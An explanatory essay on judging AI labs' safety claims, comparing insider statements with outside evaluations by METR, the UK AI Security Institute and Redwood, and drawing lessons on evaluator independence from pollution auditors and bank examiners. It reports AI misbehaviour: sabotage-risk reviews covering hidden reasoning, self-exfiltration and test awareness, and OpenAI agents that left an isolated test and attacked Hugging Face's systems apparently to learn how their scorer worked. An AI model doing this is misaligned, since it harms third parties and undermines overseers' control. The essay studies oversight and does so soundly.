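In a second essay in November, Amodei said that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and sometimes it has no real choice. Readers would learn most from a list of the occasions and what Anthropic gave up each time.

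Reassurance from an executive is weaker evidence still. Nearly every company's leaders say that its products are safe, whether or not they are.

### Staff

Signing "Pacing the Frontier" was probably a small risk for most employees. Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, all signed it, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it soon after publication. An employee risks little by publicly agreeing with her chief executive. Still, some people signed anonymously, and they may have thought signing was risky.

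Hubinger's statement was more revealing. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Many of his colleagues fear AI, and a high estimate of the danger makes his team's work look more important, so his 10% estimate is roughly what one would expect from someone in his position. But admitting that his team has no plan reflects badly on his employer and on him, and he was better placed to know whether a plan existed than to know the probability of extinction.

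Reassurances from staff deserve more weight when they are specific. Nearly any loyal employee would say that her lab's safeguards are strong, but inventing an exact count of the attacks those safeguards stopped is riskier, because an evaluator could later show that it is false.

### People who leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

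Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He did give up money, since Anthropic listed on the stock market about ten weeks later, but Mills doesn't say what the shares were worth. The equity Coxon still owned in OpenAI might have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI just as publicly, and the slowdown he wanted would have hurt both companies. He also gained attention, as his post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

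Coxon's access was narrower than some headlines implied. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to three years at the lab, but he had been at Anthropic for four months. That is long enough to learn what colleagues fear, and he was a good witness when he reported that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly confirmed this report. Coxon's charge that neither company acts responsibly is harder to assess. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do.

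Coxon also told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Hubinger agreed that they pose no such threat. Both men had just told the public to be afraid, and neither had an obvious reason to play down the present danger, so their reassurance about today's models deserves more weight than the same reassurance from a sales department.

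Earlier departures cost people different amounts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, with nearly $2 million at stake. His refusal is unusually clear evidence of sincerity, because he risked the money specifically to stay free to criticise the company. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested. They gave up future pay but probably kept what they had earned.

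Leaving for a competitor is a weaker signal of sincerity. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI over safety, and their new company made them billionaires. They may have been right about OpenAI, and they couldn't have known how rich they would become, but their sacrifice was also a business opportunity, so a reader can't infer much sincerity from it.

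### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics make two accusations that are easy to confuse. One is that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. The other is that labs want rules that would hold back their competitors. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to suit the company.

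The timing of his essay supports the suspicion. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes an unresolved commercial tension in the industry. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, while boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. Anthropic would stay ahead if every lab slowed equally.

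Some of the remedies Amodei backs would also help Anthropic, including limits on selling advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic hadn't signed an open letter supporting models that anyone can download, though the company says it has never advocated banning them. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies", but the newspaper is state-run and has its own interest in that dispute.

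The best evidence against the advertising theory is that most technology executives have played down the danger. In late 2024, a freelance journalist collected their statements for The Obsolete Newsletter. Microsoft's chief executive was "not at all worried" about human-level AI, Jeff Bezos called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction were good for business, these executives would have had a reason to join in. The journalist also found that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had become more optimistic in public as their companies grew, which is odd if fear sold their products.

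A commenter replied that Altman's record could also mean he had talked up the danger to win support for OpenAI, then played it down when safety got in the way of profit. The journalist largely agreed that this was possible. By September 2026 Altman was again calling for a slower pace, so his changes of tone no longer fit the simple pattern of executives becoming calmer as their companies grow.

Coxon says he saw senior people choose sensible phrases for the press and admit their fear to colleagues. If the fear were advertising, they would presumably have sounded more alarmed in public than in private. An employee at one of the companies also told The Obsolete Newsletter that the concern was usually genuine in private conversations. These accounts come from one person who left and one anonymous insider, but both had heard conversations that outsiders couldn't. The dates also suggest that the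 fear isn't advertising. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces his own work on the risks to 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic.

The labs' lobbying is evidence against the theory that they want regulation to hold back rivals. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 attempt to impose binding safety rules, and Bores says that OpenAI has been fighting mandatory audits. Companies that wanted heavy rules to block competitors would have welcomed at least some of these. Their opposition does support the broader complaint that labs warn about AI in public but resist regulation in private. Anthropic's position is different. According to thezvi, Amodei opposes broad preemption, which would let a federal law override stricter state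 laws.

On balance, self-interest explains when executives speak and which remedies they choose better than it explains why they are afraid, and it explains Coxon's resignation least well. Karpf's main objection would stand even if the fear were genuine, because he is asking who should control the pace of AI, and he doesn't think it should be the industry. A reader can accept Amodei's warning and still examine each of his proposals with suspicion. He was speaking against his interest when he proposed embedded evaluators, because they could expose Anthropic's own failures. His word should count for much less on limiting chip sales to China, which would mostly hurt the company's competitors.

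## Cases where insiders and outsiders assessed the same risk

Readers have to weigh the motives of people like Amodei and Coxon because they can't examine what either man saw. In a few cases, though, an outsider has examined much of a lab's evidence about a risk and published its own assessment. Most of these cases involve METR and Anthropic, whose risk reports METR has reviewed since 2025.

### Sabotage by Claude models

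In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute to a catastrophe on their own initiative, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying themselves out of the company's control. It called the risk very low but not negligible, for three main reasons. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

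In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR had read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what the company had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

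METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, and mostly agreed about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its reservation was that the model could in theory reason towards a bad goal "instinctually", without writing the goal down, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so its confidence fell only slightly.

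METR and Anthropic disagreed more at first than the final review shows. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR's agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if METR had written its assessment independently, but the exchange improved the published report.

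Anthropic redacted little from this report, and what it removed was mostly technical detail about how it trains models and filters data. METR judged that the redactions reasonably balanced competition and transparency. It asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that had mattered most to METR's own judgement, and Anthropic did so. That evidence concerned how much more capable Opus 4 could be than an earlier model.

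In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises a more serious doubt about the tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

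METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. So even with the unredacted report, METR relied partly on public evidence.

Nobody has reported a catastrophe caused by any of these models, but that barely tests either party's answer, because a catastrophe would have been unlikely even if the true risk had been as high as 1%. These reviews are more useful for checking Anthropic's reasoning than its conclusion.

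### A sound conclusion with poor support

METR's May 2026 review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it.

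Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also pointed out that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as negative.

In an invented example, a company asks ten employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all ten say no. Even if a fifth of the whole staff would have said yes, there is an 11% chance that all ten would say no. If only nine of the ten actually answered, the chance rises to 13%, so the small sample weakens the evidence far more than the miscount does. The miscount still matters because it favoured the company's conclusion, and a reader who saw only the summary could not have noticed it.

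METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. An outsider can therefore agree with a lab's conclusion while finding the lab's argument for it inadequate, and in this case the finding about the argument is more important than the agreement.

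The review also identified a gap that soon became the main issue. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but METR replied that AI might speed up research substantially well before that point, which could also be dangerous. METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning.

### Whether Anthropic's progress had doubled

By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting on exactly this kind of speed-up. Its safety framework had a threshold for it, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing research, not faster growth in computing or other inputs. By the time it gets there, Anthropic plans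 to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

In its public risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident about this because models had begun to do so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

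METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

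On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

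Anthropic and METR were looking at nearly the same number but described it differently. The small difference looked large because the threshold was 2, and 1.97 and 2.03 fall on opposite sides of it. A reader of the public report would have learned that the speed-up was below 2, but not that the company's best estimate was close to 2 or that the company thought the true figure might be higher. Nothing in the public wording was clearly false. It also isn't obvious which result would have served Anthropic's interests. Crossing the threshold would have brought expensive duties, but investors might have welcomed the news that AI was doubling the pace of research.

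### Eleven weeks inside the company

The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They took no payment from Anthropic but used free computing it provided, mostly to analyse data.

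Anthropic showed METR its test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, headcounts, forecasts and internal surveys, but in a few cases withheld relevant information as too sensitive. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics. METR believed that the two employees who worked with it most closely knew the most at Anthropic about measuring this kind of speed-up.

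METR's main measurement used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on the choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 under alternative choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR saw two possible explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

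Taking everything together, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that the team also disagreed internally.

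METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, while all causes together would have doubled it. People could therefore accept the same figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had met it.

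The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of the limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate progress on other tasks. The company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. But if AI takes over more research tasks, the pace could rise further.

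METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. An evaluator that had left after two weeks might have published a different answer, and a twelfth week might have changed METR's view again.

### What Anthropic's staff believed

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

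METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. Staff had answered with little effort, and a gain in one person's speed produces a smaller gain for the whole company. An earlier METR trial with software developers had shown how badly people can misjudge their own gains in speed.

But a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50 days. The company is about twice as fast, but an employee who thinks only of the tasks AI helps with will honestly report a 12-fold gain.

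### Forecasts made without access

Outsiders who lacked Anthropic's data had mostly expected a smaller speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. thezvi himself wasn't surprised and thought the labs' own statements had already suggested a larger speed-up.

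| Estimate | Who made it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026 | Greenblatt, outside Anthropic | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic | At least 1.5 |
| Documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | About 1.7 |
| Private August report | Anthropic | Just under 2 |
| November assessment | METR | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Slack polls, October | Anthropic's staff, about their own work | About 12 |

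The figures don't all measure quite the same thing, and nobody has a perfect measurement to compare them with. If METR is about right, Anthropic's official estimates were closer than the outside forecast, and both were much closer than the employees' impressions, if those are applied to the whole company.

Unreleased models explain much of the gap. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. METR could also plot Anthropic's internal models, and including them ruled out that argument. It also explains why METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5.

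*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outsider's analysis of the Mythos jump from public data, considered whether Anthropic had simply used more computing than usual, in which case the jump might be temporary. It couldn't settle the question because it found no reliable computing figures for recent models. METR had the figures and could rule out faster growth in computing as the cause of the speed-up over the year.

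The November assessment did not refute all outside scepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast in everything they do, including meetings. This doubt concerns labour rather than progress. A company could double its progress with much less than four times the labour, or need more than four times if experiments hold it back, so METR's estimate neither confirms nor refutes the doubt.

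### What the redactions removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, on which the forecast of further acceleration largely depends.

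Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore can't check METR's interpretation and has to rely on its judgement more than METR considers ideal. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's redactions were small enough for readers to follow most of the argument.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might give other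 developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

His argument is reasonable, and it also serves Anthropic's interests. Keeping the causes of the speed-up secret protects both the public from a faster race and the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were needed for each purpose. Anthropic could, however, keep the details from competitors without keeping them from everybody. thezvi, who would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

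### Anthropic's later answer

Just before METR's reports came out, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes another amendment, filed on 10 November, in which the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold. The company explained that its decision reflected how fast it was progressing overall and how capable it expected later models to be, not the performance of the models it already had.

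The day before, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where research is heading.

Within a week of METR's reports, Anthropic gave an answer close to METR's. That doesn't prove METR right about July, because Anthropic's decision concerned its expectations in November and both organisations had worked from the same internal data. The public documents also don't show whether research had sped up since August or Anthropic had changed how it interpreted the evidence. But expectations had always counted under the framework, and the company had privately thought in August that it might already be above 2, so its public statement that month now looks less cautious than its private one.

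McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay. METR could check how fast the company was moving because it had the data, but no outsider has published a similar check of the delay.

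### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results that August. They used the same interface as customers, but with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. The testers were outsiders to the company they examined, but unlike most outsiders, they knew from daily work how such models are built.

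Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude in most of its simulated scenarios. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including dangerous requests. Anthropic also saw sycophancy in models from both companies. OpenAI had missed this problem in GPT-4o that April.

OpenAI found that Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker than o3 at resisting some attempts to get around its safety training. Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke made-up facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

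Anthropic had an obvious reason to find fault with a rival's model, so its finding that o3 compared well with its own models is more credible than the same praise from OpenAI would be. But each company had a reason to be polite, because it knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. The tests were also biased, because each lab had designed its tests around its own models, and an unfamiliar model could do badly on them for reasons that had little to do with safety.

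Neither company saw the other's training data, internal models or monitoring, so the exercise covered only how released products behaved. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it released shortly before publication, was much better on sycophancy, invented facts and misuse, but this was again a lab's account of its own model.

### A government test of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The claim was both alarming and good advertising, so sceptics had reason to want an outside test.

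The UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Mythos Preview within days. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level cybersecurity challenges. It was also the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Opus 4.6.

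The institute had no shares in Anthropic and no product to sell, and its result made it hard to dismiss the company's claim as hype. However, Anthropic had mostly described how well the model found flaws in software, while the institute measured whether it could carry out a long attack. The simulated network also had no defenders on watch and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute wouldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. After the test, a reader could be fairly sure that Mythos Preview's abilities were real but still not know how much damage it could do.

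### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the disputed facts concerned harm that had already happened. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working on an isolated cybersecurity test, but they attacked Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when it moved to contain them.

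Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing on its own computers during the tests. But Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, made it public first because OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on them. Access gives insiders an advantage only if a person or a working system is examining the evidence.

OpenAI then let outsiders read the logs. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own technical report, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the investigation, also reported. According to Fortune, the main finding was that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The outside reports therefore didn't describe a much bigger or smaller incident than OpenAI did.

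METR's most distinctive contribution was its interpretation of why the agents attacked. METR thought they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. This matters for preventing another attack because a lab can protect the answers, but agents that investigate how a test scores them may attack almost anything that might reveal how the scoring works. A judgement about motive is also harder to verify than a count of agents, because it depends on how accurately the agents' written reasoning reflects why they acted.

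METR and Redwood worked mainly from OpenAI's logs. They could therefore check how OpenAI interpreted its records, but were much less able to check whether the records were complete. Hugging Face had records of its own systems, so it was the only party in this case whose evidence didn't come through OpenAI.

### The comparisons side by side

| Question | Lab's answer | Outsider's access | Outsider's answer | Later evidence |
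|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might Opus 4 or 4.1 commit catastrophic sabotage? (2025) | Very low risk | METR: unredacted report, internal documents, interviews | Agreed, with three significant issues | No known catastrophe, a weak test |
| Might Opus 4.6 do so? (March 2026) | Very low risk | METR: unredacted report and other materials | Agreed, but doubted the tests | No known catastrophe, a weak test |
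| Might Opus 4.6 cause a catastrophe by automating research? (May 2026) | Very low risk | METR: some non-public material | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate | METR's own tests supported the conclusion |
| Had AI doubled Anthropic's pace? (August to November 2026) | Not yet | METR: 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | Plausibly by July, probably by October | Anthropic declared the threshold met in November |
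| How do a rival's models behave? (2025) | Each lab had its own tests | OpenAI and Anthropic: released models, fewer safeguards | Strengths and weaknesses on both sides | OpenAI reported improvements in GPT-5 |
| How good is Mythos Preview at hacking? (April 2026) | Exceptionally good at finding flaws | UK institute: the model itself | Very capable against an undefended network | Unknown for well-defended systems |
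| What happened at Hugging Face? (July 2026) | OpenAI's agents broke in | METR and Redwood: OpenAI's logs | Agreed on the scale, added a motive | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first |

The outsiders rarely overturned a lab's conclusion. They more often found that its evidence was weak or its wording too favourable. Outsiders can make these comparisons only at labs that let them in, so these cases are not enough to conclude that labs' conclusions are usually right.

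Suppose five of ten labs have sound risk assessments. If four of those five admit a reviewer but only one of the other five does, reviewers will approve four of the five assessments they see. The public will hear of an 80% success rate when the true rate is 50%, even if every reviewer is honest and competent.

The sample is even narrower in practice, because all four METR reviews cover Anthropic's risk reports, and no comparable outside review covers the risk assessments of Mistral or DeepSeek. METR says that xAI has given it access for evaluations, but testing a company's model involves much less than checking its private account of the danger against its public one. A lab that gives outsiders access also influences which questions they can ask, as Anthropic did when it kept some topics out of the interviews.

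Being open can also make a lab look worse. Anthropic's public report in August was more reassuring than its private one, and readers know this only because the company showed METR both. A lab that had done the same thing but let no outsiders see its private report would now have a better reputation than Anthropic. For most labs, nobody outside the company knows whether a private version exists or how far it differs from the published one.

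## What makes an external evaluator independent

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, decided which records METR could see, and redacted much of the evidence from the assessment that METR published in November 2026. But Anthropic didn't pay METR for the work and couldn't change METR's conclusions. METR was therefore partly independent, and most outside evaluators are in a similar position.

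### Six ways to depend on a lab

An evaluator is independent of a lab to the extent that the lab can't reward it for a favourable report or punish it for an unfavourable one. That depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, who decides what it examines, who controls its access to evidence, who can edit its report, and where its staff have worked or hope to work next.

Choosing the evaluator gives a lab influence over the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose a safeguard has a serious flaw, and five evaluators with different methods each have an independent 20% chance of missing it. If somebody else picks one at random, the lab has a 20% chance of a clean report. If the lab can try all five in confidence and publish whichever report it likes best, that chance rises to 67%. The lab may need fewer attempts if it knows from past work which evaluators tend to be lenient.

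An evaluator may have full control over its report and still be asked only a narrow question. For example, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters. It could do that review perfectly without learning whether Anthropic has its internal agents under control.

Control over access gives a lab power even over evaluators who take no fee. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", in a report carried by The Indian Express. A lab may also restrict access for security reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether those reasons are genuine. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

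A lab can influence a report even if it has no right to edit it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after feedback from OpenAI. The two evaluators stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about deterring labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

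METR made similar concessions in its study of four labs' internal models in early 2026. It offered the companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without publicity. METR also says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note in the text.

Finally, career prospects can make evaluators dependent on labs. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and staff at any evaluator may hope for a job at a lab, where shares could make them rich. A ban on moving directly between evaluators and labs would help, but few people have the skills to evaluate AI systems, and some of them might then go straight to a lab instead.

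### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when auditors lose some of these ties, in an industry where a second measurement can show whether the auditor reported the first honestly. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 factories and worked with the state's environmental regulator to change those rules for them.

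For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also ran back-checks, in which independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates. According to the back-checks, 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters cleaned up.

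Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. However, the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

AI evaluation lacks nearly all of these conditions. No central body assigns evaluators to labs, and no common fund pays them. Random assignment would be difficult even with such a body, because so few organisations can do the work. Gujarat's regulator could also penalise factories that broke a legal limit, so factories had a reason to cut pollution once auditors reported truthfully. When a lab exceeds a threshold in its own safety framework, it has often agreed only to take precautions that it wrote itself.

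Back-checks, in which someone repeats an inspector's measurements, are the hardest safeguard to copy in AI safety. An engineer can measure a chimney again with the same instrument, but nobody can measure whether a catastrophe was "very unlikely". A second team could still repeat many of the measurements behind that judgement, such as how often a monitor catches a misbehaving agent or how a model scores on a test of hacking. Evaluators would have less reason to be generous if they knew that someone might repeat any of these measurements.

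The dishonesty in Gujarat was probably also cruder than any we would expect from METR or Accenture. A reading just under the limit suggests that the auditor knew what the factory wanted. The pressures on a careful evaluator are more likely to affect which problems it pursues and how strongly it words them, as METR says happened in its own case, and back-checks wouldn't detect much of that.

### Bond ratings and bank examiners

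Credit ratings show that evaluators can be more lenient when the companies they judge pay for judgements that others rely on. Moody's began charging bond issuers for its ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers too. The difference then disappeared, though both agencies had reputations to protect throughout. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities, but Congress settled for a study of the idea.

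Large American banks have resident examiners, who work inside the bank but are employed by a government regulator. The law entitles them to see the bank's records, and the bank can't replace them if it dislikes their conclusions. One of these regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gets most of its money from fees that banks are required to pay, so a bank can't threaten to withhold them. An evaluator can therefore be fairly independent of the companies that fund it, provided they have no choice about paying.

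Legal powers didn't prevent examiners from becoming too close to the banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its performance before the financial crisis. He described a culture in which examiners deferred to banks and staff were afraid to speak up. Having many examiners didn't guarantee success either. Roughly 100 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when trades by its London office cost the bank more than $6 billion.

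### METR's terms at Anthropic

According to Clubic, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The six METR employees who began work there in autumn 2026 have company computers, desks and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or model architectures. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they matter enough, but someone inside the company has to approve it first.

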